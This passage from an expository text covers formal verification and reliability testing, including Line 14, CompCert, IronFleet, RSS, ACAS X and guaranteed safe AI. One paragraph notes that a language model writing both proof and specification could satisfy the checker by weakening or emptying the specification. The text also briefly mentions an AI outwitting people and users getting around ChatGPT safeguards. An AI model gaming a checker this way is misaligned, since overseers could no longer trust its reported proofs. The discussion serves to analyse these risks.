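The engineers of Line 14 used the B method, in which developers write a model of what the software must do, refine it in stages until a tool can translate it into code, and prove each stage. Abrial, who invented the method, gives the totals in *Formal Methods*. The engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, which produced 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. The method generated 27,800 statements to prove. Software proved almost 92 percent automatically, and people had to guide the proofs of the other 8.1 percent, about 2,250.

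Abrial puts this interactive work at 7.1 person-months. For a later driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, he gives 4.6 person-months for 158,000 lines of Ada. Per line of code, Line 14's proof looks about 200 times cheaper than seL4's, but most of that gap comes from what the two figures count. Abrial did not take his from timesheets. He assumed that an engineer completes 15 interactive proofs a day, and he left out the work of writing the B models, where much of the thinking takes place. Line 14's code was also easier to prove. It runs in a fixed cycle of 350 milliseconds that nothing can interrupt, whereas a kernel has to manage interrupts and shared memory. (Bonvoisin gives 150,000 lines of Ada for Line 14 instead of 86,000, which would make the proof cheaper still per line.)

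Proof also removed the cost of unit tests, which check parts of a program separately. The engineers ran none and relied on tests of the whole system, all of which passed. The method's promoters report that neither those tests nor later operation revealed a bug in the proved software. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) adds that the software stayed in use when the line was extended. CLEARSY sells the proof tool, so it has a commercial interest in the method's success. A serious accident on a driverless metro would have become public, but a minor fault that staff repaired might not have.

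The engineers used B only for the safety-critical third of the program. It did not cover real-time behaviour or the underlying system software. At Roissy, the developers adapted a requirements document from a shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, which caused problems that they discovered only while building the model. This later project had better tools and its proofs took less work, but its requirements caused more trouble.

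### Random programs against a proved compiler

People who did not build a piece of proved software are better placed to certify that it has no faults. Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah provided an independent check for compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes their tool, Csmith, which writes random C programs. Csmith must take care to give each program only one correct result, because the C standard leaves the effect of many constructions undefined. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions and compared the results. If one version gave a different result from the others, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong.

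"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing in which more than 325 previously unknown bugs were reported to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program.

Six of CompCert's silent errors were in the front end, which had no proof. The front end reads the source code and prepares it for the rest of the compiler. In one case, the source program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled program evaluated the test as false.

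Two further bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One of the processor's instructions has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description omitted that limit. CompCert could therefore generate an instruction that does not exist on the real processor, even though the theorem was true of the processor as described. The developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would catch numbers that were too large, and it did.

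The researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no bugs in its middle end, the part that rearranges programs to make them faster. In two widely used compilers without a proof, many of the bugs they reported were in the middle end: 49 of 79 in GCC and 75 of 202 in LLVM.

Csmith found no faults in CompCert's middle end, which is strong evidence for the proof. But Csmith did not generate programs with floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so it could not have found faults in how CompCert handles them. A compiler can also pass Csmith's tests without a proof. In 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, reported that a million tests overnight had found no crash or mistranslation in LLVM. LLVM reached that point only after years of repairs, many of them in response to faults Csmith had found, whereas CompCert's middle end passed without such repairs.

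### Sixteen bugs in three proved distributed systems

A distributed system spreads its work over several computers, which must agree on their data even when machines crash and the network loses messages. The rules for reaching agreement, called protocols, are hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and documentation, deliberately disrupting network and file operations, and checking whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

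| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before safely writing the new copy, so a crash in between lost both |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once |

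Nine of the 11 bugs in the first row made servers crash or hang. Most arose because the proof relied on a false assumption about the software's surroundings. For example, Verdi's developers assumed that a server would receive a whole request in one piece, but the network can deliver it in several.

One of these crashes occurred inside code generated from a proved function. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory. The proof covered the list the function would return but not the memory needed to build it, so the theorem was true even though the code crashed.

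The gap in IronFleet's specification was harder to classify. The program filtered out repeated requests, but when the researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not require each request to be carried out exactly once. The researchers still called it a bug because most applications depend on that guarantee. Better proof tools could not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the system should do.

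After more than eight months, the researchers had found no mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four comparable systems without proofs. Their explanation is that a fault in proved code goes undetected only if a second fault, in the specification or the verifier, happens to mask it.

The comparison is imperfect because the unproved systems were mostly much larger and had many more users to report problems. Fonseca and colleagues themselves warned against comparing the totals. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, objected that proved systems should instead be compared with systems checked by other methods. He asked which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. That is the right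 question for anyone with a budget, but neither bug study can answer it, because neither compared teams given the same money.

None of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems involved proved code breaking the property that its developers had proved. IronFleet had the least unproved code, and the researchers found no bugs in the code connecting it to its surroundings. A team with a limited budget for testing proved software should spend it on the specification and on the code that connects the software to its surroundings.

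### What cheaper proof would change

Language models can write both programs and proof scripts, and they are unusually well suited to proof scripts because the proof checker rejects bad proofs. A model may produce a hundred bad proofs before a good one, but nobody has to trust the model or read its proofs. By the 2009 figures, seL4 took about 23 person-years, and it would have taken a little under 3 if the proof had required no work.

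Reducing the proof work for later changes might matter more. A team that faces another person-year of proof for a small feature will often leave the feature out, or leave it unproved. If proofs took less work, developers could also extend their theorems to code they now take on trust. Both CompCert and seL4 expanded their proofs in this way. CompCert's main developer extended its proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to the Utah team's bug reports, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer make the development version produce wrong code.

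Most of the remaining difficulty would then be in the specification, because no checker can reject a specification for being the wrong one. Checkers accepted both the seven-line change to IronFleet and a client program for Chapar in which the programmer had written a check that could never fail, since it repeated a condition the program had just tested. A model that may write the specification as well as the proof can satisfy the checker by weakening the specification, or even leaving it empty.

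Automatic search also depends more on the tools around the checker working correctly. When IronFleet's prover crashed, its build tool would report success for any program, even one that asserted something false. An engineer who had struggled with a proof for a week might be suspicious if it suddenly passed, but an automatic search that keeps whatever the tool accepts would keep that result. The more attempts the search makes, the more chances it has to hit such a fault. Rechecking the finished proof with a small independent program, as Isabelle allows, would remove much of this risk.

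People also learn from doing the proof. The seL4 team wrote the abstract specification in about four person-months, but then made some 300 changes to it during the first refinement proof, and another 200 to the executable specification. About half of the changes related to bugs in the design or its algorithms. The team found these bugs because a proof failed and somebody had to work out why. A language model faced with a failed proof could change either the program or the specification until they agreed. The checker tests only whether they agree, so a person still has to decide which of the two was wrong.

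Proofs that take less human work could also help find requirements missing from a specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately damages a program, by disabling statements or changing conditions, and then runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may lack a requirement. The tool exposed IronFleet's missing rule about repeated requests in three functions, after an average of 18 attempts in one, 377 in another and 8,015 in the third. Thousands of attempts would be impractical if people had to repair the proof by hand each time.

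The method finds only behaviour that programmers built and forgot to specify, so it would not have exposed the zoo's leaking damper.

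## Proofs that include a model of the environment

A proof that covers the zoo's damper needs equations for the turnstile as well as for the code, because the damper is not part of any program. Control engineers have long written equations for machines and their surroundings, and Harper hoped to build the natural science of autonomous robots on these equations. He thought the most promising basis was the proof of *stability*, which shows that a system returns to the state its designers want after a disturbance.

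### Stability within bounds

The standard method comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. An engineer looks for a quantity that is zero in the desired state and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If the equations of motion make this quantity fall whenever it is above zero, the system must head back to the desired state. The engineer doesn't have to calculate every path the system might take.

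Take a small delivery vehicle that must stay within 1 metre of the middle of its lane. Let x be its distance from the middle. The vehicle steers back at half a metre per second for each metre of error, while a crosswind pushes it sideways at d metres per second:

dx/dt = −0.5x + d

With V = x² as the Lyapunov function, the rate of change is

dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −x² + 2xd

In still air d is zero, so V always falls and the vehicle returns to the middle. If the wind never pushes at more than 0.4 metres per second, dV/dt is at most −x² + 0.8|x|, which is negative whenever the vehicle is more than 0.8 metres from the middle. A vehicle that starts within 0.8 metres of the middle therefore stays within that distance, however the wind varies below its limit.

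If the wind pushes steadily at 0.6 metres per second, the steering balances it only at 1.2 metres from the middle of the lane. A vehicle that starts in the middle leaves its lane after about 3.6 seconds, although every part of it works as designed. A shorter gust of the same strength would not push it out. When the wind exceeds the bound, the proof therefore no longer guarantees safety, but an accident is not certain.

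Harper also recommended *viability theory*, which he traced to W. Ross Ashby's work in the 1950s and regarded as a more general form of Lyapunov's theory. The engineer looks for all the states from which some action can still keep the system safe, rather than checking one controller. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs v²/8 metres to stop from speed v, so at 20 m/s it needs 50 metres. If it is 45 metres from a wall at that speed, no controller can stop it in time, so it is already outside the safe region even though it has not hit anything yet.

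Finding such regions takes a lot of computation. If an engineer divides each quantity into 100 steps, distance and speed give 10,000 states to check, but six quantities give a trillion. Harper thought that the version of the theory proposed for robots needed refinement before designers could use it. In his own method, he chose a Lyapunov function first and derived the controller from it. By October 2000 he had made this work in simulations of a cart balancing a pole, and he wrote that nobody yet knew the method's limits.

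Engineers already use a simpler form of the idea. In a nuclear plant, a protection system keeps pressure, temperature and neutron flux within fixed limits, without a detailed picture of what is happening in the core. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call the regions within such limits "viability domains" and recommend them for systems whose inner workings are too complicated to model.

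### The environmental limit

A stability proof covers only disturbances within the bounds it assumes, so we also need to know how often real disturbances exceed them. Harper realised that this sets a minimum accident rate, however reliable the system's internal parts are. This minimum, the *environmental limit*, is the rate of accidents caused by events beyond what the system can handle.

He gave no figures, but simple ones show the effect. Suppose that disturbances beyond the bounds arrive at 10⁻⁶ per hour, that each one causes an accident, and that internal failures are a separate cause. For such small rates, the total is the sum of the two:

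| Internal failures per hour | Disturbances beyond the bounds per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.000 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.100 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.600 × 10⁻⁶ |

Making the internal parts a hundred times more reliable, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, lowers the total by only about 9 percent, while halving the rate of excessive disturbances lowers it by 45 percent. Harper suggested that developers may gain little by pushing internal failures below about a tenth of the environmental limit. At that point the total is 1.1 times the limit, so eliminating internal failures entirely would lower it by only one eleventh.

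The rule is sound advice about where to spend money, but it doesn't establish whether the total failure rate is acceptable. If the environmental limit were 10⁻⁴ per hour, a supplier following the rule could stop at 10⁻⁵ for internal failures, when the right response might be to keep the product off the market. Adding the two rates is also valid only if the two causes don't interact. A vehicle with a weak steering motor can tolerate less wind, so better parts may lower the environmental limit too.

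Designers can also lower the limit directly. If the delivery vehicle steered back twice as strongly, the 0.6 metre-per-second wind would hold it only 0.6 metres from the middle. Its operator could also keep it indoors on windy days. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, recommend this kind of restriction for automated cars. They advise developers to look first for ways to prevent uncertainty, such as a simpler design or a narrower range of permitted conditions, because prevention makes further measures unnecessary. The limit therefore depends on the system and how it is used, and developers should try to reduce it before they apply Harper's rule.

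Determining the limit is harder. Harper proposed using historical data on how often disturbances of each size occur. This is feasible for wind, though an event with a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour happens about once in 114 years, so engineers would have to extrapolate from shorter records. But no graph of frequency against size would have included the shadow that made Leveson's car swerve.

Gansch and Adee, of the car-parts maker Bosch, treat such gaps in a model as a separate kind of uncertainty, which they call *ontological*. They imagine an astronomer whose model contains two planets. More observations make the orbit estimates more precise, but if there is a third planet, the model is still wrong. They think developers can never completely disregard this uncertainty in an open environment, and they expect observation after release to deal with it better than anything built into the car. Any calculated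 environmental limit leaves out events nobody has thought of, so the true accident rate may be higher.

### A safe distance between two cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules for automated cars, with proofs about what follows if a car obeys them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They required that the car never *cause* an accident, rather than never be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. They based this requirement on the legal duty to take reasonable care. The rules allow reasonable assumptions about other people, because a driver who has to allow for the worst that anyone might do can't drive at all.

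The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Suppose that both cars travel in the same direction in one lane and never reverse. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react and may even accelerate during it, then brakes until it stops. The safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·a_rear) − v_f² / (2·a_front)

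or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a_acc is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, a_rear is the least braking it then applies, and a_front is the hardest braking the front car applies. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last is the distance in which the front car stops.

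The proof depends on when the gap between the cars is smallest. The model assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end, and the formula ensures that the cars are still apart at the end. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors extend this to a whole journey by induction. Each time the distance becomes unsafe, the car must respond as the rule requires until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped.

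Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 1 second to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that second, so it covers 31.5 metres and reaches 33 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 136 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 56. The safe distance is therefore about 111 metres. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 181.5 metres after the response second, and the safe distance rises to about 157 metres.

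The theorem is the same in both cases. Suppose that the engineers enter 4 m/s² for braking, but worn tyres and a heavy load reduce the real figure to 3 m/s². The car keeps its 111 metres, as specified, and in the worst case hits the stationary car ahead at 16.5 m/s, or about 59 km/h. As with the turnstile's damper, safety depends on a number that somebody has to measure, here for that car on that road.

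Engineers could choose very cautious numbers, but 111 metres is already a gap of 3.7 seconds at that speed, and other drivers will move into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than a_front, and that a very large a_front leads to extremely defensive driving. They want regulators to set these values, which would also mean deciding which behaviour by other drivers a car may be unprepared for.

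The automated car's developers could reduce the safe distance from 111 metres to about 86, without assuming more about other drivers, by forbidding the car to accelerate during the response time whenever the gap approaches the limit. As with the turnstile, a stronger specification allows weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the rule for following another car with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. The researchers then compiled the proved model into Python code and ran it in a traffic simulator, with monitors that measured how closely the simulation matched the model. If an unproved version crashes a car in testing, they can use the counterexample to find which part of the formal model was wrong.

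However, a simulator is itself a model of the road and can be wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that other drivers react to what an automated car does, so a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one version of the driving software may fail for the next. For example, if the new version occasionally makes a strange movement that confuses people, the simulator may not model their reaction. They direct this argument at companies that want to replace road testing with simulation, but it applies equally to the environment model in a proof.

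### ACAS X: proving where advice is safe

ACAS X, which the FAA developed to succeed the collision-avoidance system TCAS II, looks up its advice to climb or descend in a precomputed table. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the core table defines 29,212,664 regions in a space of five quantities, which gives at least half a trillion cases, too many to feasibly verify directly.

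Researchers therefore worked from the physics. For each possible advisory, they calculated the *safe region*, the set of relative positions and speeds from which following the advisory avoids a collision, and proved the result in KeYmaera X. Anyone can then compare the table's advice with the proved region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of the theorem, here with L for the safe region:

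(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The part before the arrow means that some simple initial conditions hold and the current advisory is safe. The brackets describe one cycle, and the star allows any number of repetitions. In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory and checks that it is in the safe region, or keeps the old one. Then the pilot accelerates up or down and the aircraft move. The theorem is that no sequence of such cycles leads to a collision.

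The model needs assumptions to make this provable. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) describes how the model represents each aircraft as a flat cylinder and reduces the encounter to two dimensions, height and horizontal distance. The model also needs a limit on how long pilots take to react. Suppose that two aircraft at the same height will meet in 25 seconds and must pass at least 30 metres apart vertically. Following a correct advisory, one pilot accelerates upwards at 2.5 m/s² until the aircraft is climbing at 7.5 m/s. A pilot who reacts after 5 seconds gains about 139 metres. One who is busy with something else and reacts after 20 seconds gains only about 26 metres, so the aircraft pass too close together.

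"A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System" (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) compared its safe regions with the version of ACAS X then in development and found cases in which the advisory conflicted with the safety theorem. A conflict did not always mean that the aircraft would collide, because the simplest safe region requires the advisory to work without any later correction, whereas ACAS X can change its advice as the encounter develops. Engineers had to look at each case and decide whether the ACAS X advisory table or the model was at fault.

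Later work required weaker assumptions and less manual effort. The 2021 proofs treat the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions and may, perhaps out of confusion, interfere with the escape. Because such a proof covers every decision the other pilot could make, it only has to assume limits on how the aircraft can move. The original KeYmaera X proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction with the tool. The 2022 paper presents a method that automatically derives an explicit formula for the safe region from the aircraft's path.

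### What proofs about neural networks cover

An aircraft's motion follows equations that engineers know, but a neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set by training. These numbers are all available, so a computer can still prove properties of the network. In many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

A small example network has one input x, which can be anywhere from 1 to 3. One unit computes max(0, x − 1), another computes max(0, 2 − x), and the output is their sum. A verifier that bounds each unit separately finds that they range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 1, so it can only prove that the output is between 0 and 3. Splitting the problem at x = 2 gives tighter bounds. When x is between 1 and 2, the output is (x − 1) + (2 − x), which is always 1. When x is between 2 and 3, the output is x − 1,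 which is between 1 and 2. This proves that the output is at least 1 for every allowed input, without testing each one. But each unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases. Much of the research is on how to avoid most of these splits.

This works well when the inputs are physical quantities. "Reluplex" (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined 45 networks that replaced a large table in a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 units and five inputs, such as distance and speed. The paper proved, for example, that for inputs within stated ranges, one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

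When the inputs are pixels from a camera, nobody can write a formula over them that means "there is a pedestrian ahead". Researchers usually prove *local robustness* instead, which means that if no pixel in a given picture changes by more than a small amount, the network's answer stays the same. This does not show that the answer was right. It also would not have covered Leveson's shadow, which changes some pixels a great deal.

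The next step is to prove properties of the network and the machine it controls together. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow a pipe or cable in currents its designers only partly knew. Its developers verified the neural networks that label parts of the sonar image, and some aspects of the complete control loop. They also used simulation, and recalculated during operation which positions the vehicle could reach, to allow for uncertainty about its surroundings. The proof covers parts of the mission, and other kinds of evidence support the rest.

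In another of their examples, researchers checked a robotic arm for catching space debris. Requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. In June 2026, Farrell and colleagues still listed how to model unpredictable surroundings and black-box components among the open problems, and they considered the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

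A *neural certificate* adapts Lyapunov's idea to learned controllers by using a trained network as the quantity V. Training produces a candidate, and a separate verifier checks that the candidate falls wherever it should, which is much easier than finding it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, describes this approach as promising for cases such as a neural network that controls a power grid, where an ordinary closed-form proof may be out of reach. The result still depends on the equations used to model the grid, just as the delivery vehicle's proof depended on assumptions about the wind.

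### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), by seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes the same approach for AI in general. It defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model is K and the safety specification is close to R, because it concerns outcomes in the world and not just the system's outputs.

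They argue that testing cannot give comparable assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas engineers with a better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The example supports Harper's natural science as much as it supports formal proof, since the theory was about loads and materials. Better steel and inspection presumably helped too.

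The proposal's possible uses range from modest to very ambitious. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will not make certain pathogens requires only a narrow specification, while proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a model of how people use advice. Where people are involved, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should specify a set of possible behaviours, without predicting which will occur, and that the verifier should check all of them. For example, RSS covers any braking by the front car up to 8 m/s².

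They anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. One of their replies is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a million steps, this gives 99.9 percent if ε is one in a billion, but only 37 percent if ε is one in a million. The formula is correct, but to use it somebody has to know ε, which must cover events that nobody has thought of. Gansch and Adee's third planet is a problem for this reply too.

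Another reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument has some force for an AI that deliberately outwits people, but it doesn't apply to one that causes harm because it misunderstands its surroundings, as the automated car did. Even if an AI can outwit people, its accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can audit.

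Their most convincing reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and formal-methods researchers defended conditional proofs in the same way. The reply shows that the approach is no worse than other methods in this respect, but not that the guarantee will be strong.

Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the proposal from long experience with conventional critical systems. They divide the development of these systems into eight steps and find only three in guaranteed safe AI: a model of the environment, safety requirements and verification. In their view, the most serious omissions are hazard analysis (a systematic search for ways in which the system could do harm), validation of the requirements, and the assurance case that ties all the evidence together. They also consider these the most difficult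 and failure-prone steps. They say that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, but that inadequate validation of requirements has contributed to every such accident caused by the aircraft's systems. They do not give a count of these accidents.

They allow that the missing steps may be implicit. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to safety, which nobody could attempt without some kind of hazard analysis, and suggest using AI to criticise proposed specifications and find cases in which two candidates differ. But requiring the model to include every relevant effect does not provide a method for finding those effects. The objection therefore stands against the 2024 paper, though developers could add the missing steps without giving up any of its mathematics.

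The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical uses, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled a planned competition to develop specialised AI for the work. He explained in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that general models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

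The programme moved the £18 million for that competition to software tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann, his successor, also thought international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely to come in time, and had turned to making society more resilient. Her plan gives more attention to what Bloomfield and Rushby found missing. She notes that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the plan funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples in them. It also includes monitoring during operation to detect when observations no longer fit the model.

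The programme is due to end in late 2027. It has committed all its money for tools but still has some for applications, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites proposals in quarterly batches for a small number of projects. The initial focus is cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. A firewall's requirements mostly concern messages, which it can inspect directly, so the proof needs a much smaller world model than a proof about a power grid or a public road would.

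## Statistical testing before a system enters service

Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail in use by running the finished system in realistic conditions and counting its failures. This is more direct than a proof about a power grid or a road, which depends on a model of the world that somebody has to check. A realistic test can reveal errors in the program, the processor, the specification and the assumptions about the environment, even if the engineers don't know in advance which of them is wrong.

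### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, and we divide a test of T hours into n short intervals. The chance of a failure in each interval is about λT/n, so the chance of no failures during the test is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT).

The engineers want a test that a system with a failure rate of λ or worse would rarely pass. For a confidence of C, they make the test long enough that a system failing at exactly λ would pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

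e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C)/λ

The value of −ln(1 − C) is about 3.0 for 95 percent confidence and 4.6 for 99 percent. For a system that acts only when called on, the number of demands replaces the number of hours.

| Claim | Confidence | Failure-free test needed |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 95% | 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years |
| No more than 10⁻⁴ failures per demand | 99% | 46,000 demands |
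| No more than 10⁻³ failures per demand | 99% | 4,600 demands |

A confidence level of 95 percent means that a system that misses the target would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that a system that passed meets the target also depends on what the engineers knew beforehand. It equals the confidence level if they considered every value of the failure rate λ equally plausible before the test.

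Good systems often fail a test that allows no failures. To have a 90 percent chance of passing at 95 percent confidence, a system must have a true failure rate of about 1/28 of λ, the rate the engineers want to claim. They can plan from the outset to allow one failure, but the test must then last 4.7/λ instead of 3.0/λ.

Tests of a few thousand demands are feasible, and engineers have used them on a nuclear plant. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the licensing of Sizewell B in Britain in the early 1990s. The software in its primary protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because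 a simpler hardware system provided backup protection. The regulators accepted that figure because of the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Engineers ran extensive statistical tests only after the regulators had licensed the reactor, and the results supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

### The conditions behind the formula

The calculation is valid only under these conditions:

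- Each test case is as likely to come up in the test as in real use.
- The check on the results, which testers call the *oracle*, notices every failure.
- Nobody changes the system during the test or after it.
- The chance of failure is the same in every trial, whatever happened in earlier ones.

Daniels and Tudor argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) that most software breaks the last condition because it keeps information from one run to the next. For example, a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter on each run, and gives a wrong result when the counter returns to zero, works 65,535 times and then fails. By the formula, a tester who stopped just before the failure would have 99 percent confidence that the failure probability was below about 1 in 14,000, even though the next run was certain to fail.

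Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that this tester never defined a valid trial. A trial needs a fixed starting state, an input and a result that counts as either success or failure, and earlier trials must not affect it. His example is a simplified device for shutting down a reactor. It monitors one input line and must send a shutdown command if the line stays high for a set time. It then clears all its memory before its next activation. Each shutdown request is therefore a fresh trial, and the nuclear industry has decades of experience of the conditions in which such requests arise.

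The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a safety interlock that keeps no state, and Ladkin accepts that nobody should take a number of hours from a standard and apply it indiscriminately to programs. *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a system safety mailing list, gives more examples that the simple model fits badly, including software that developers update often and software on multicore machines. Self-driving software has all of these features.

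Daniels and Tudor also describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing and then fails on the first leap day. Under the formula, 35,040 hours without failure support a claim, at 95 percent confidence, of no more than one failure in about 11,700 hours, or 16 months. A program that fails once in four years meets that claim. Daniels and Tudor say the record would have given a high degree of confidence that the program was correct, but the formula supports much less than that.

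The example does show a danger with fleets. A thousand copies running for two weeks also accumulate well over 35,000 hours, but the two weeks may not include a leap day, and when one comes all the copies fail together. Adding up hours from many copies is valid only if the copies encounter the variety of conditions that one copy would over a long time.

### Why finding and fixing faults is not enough

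Few programs pass a long test at the first attempt, so developers repair each fault they find and test again. Statisticians have built *reliability growth models* to estimate from the times between failures how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied one to a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
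|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini had consistently seen the same pattern in their other work. They suggest, plausibly, that faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so developers remove those early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

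Most growth models also assume that every repair works. A bad repair can add a new fault worse than the old one, and the only way to rule this out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. For a very demanding target, the developers then need as much testing as they would for a new program.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight program that handles ten inputs a second and must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. That allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. They took data from an experiment on six programs and generously assumed that each would keep improving at its early rate until it reached the target. Finding only the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000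 years, depending on the program.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time before a system at the target rate fails once is:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
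| 1 per month | 16 days |

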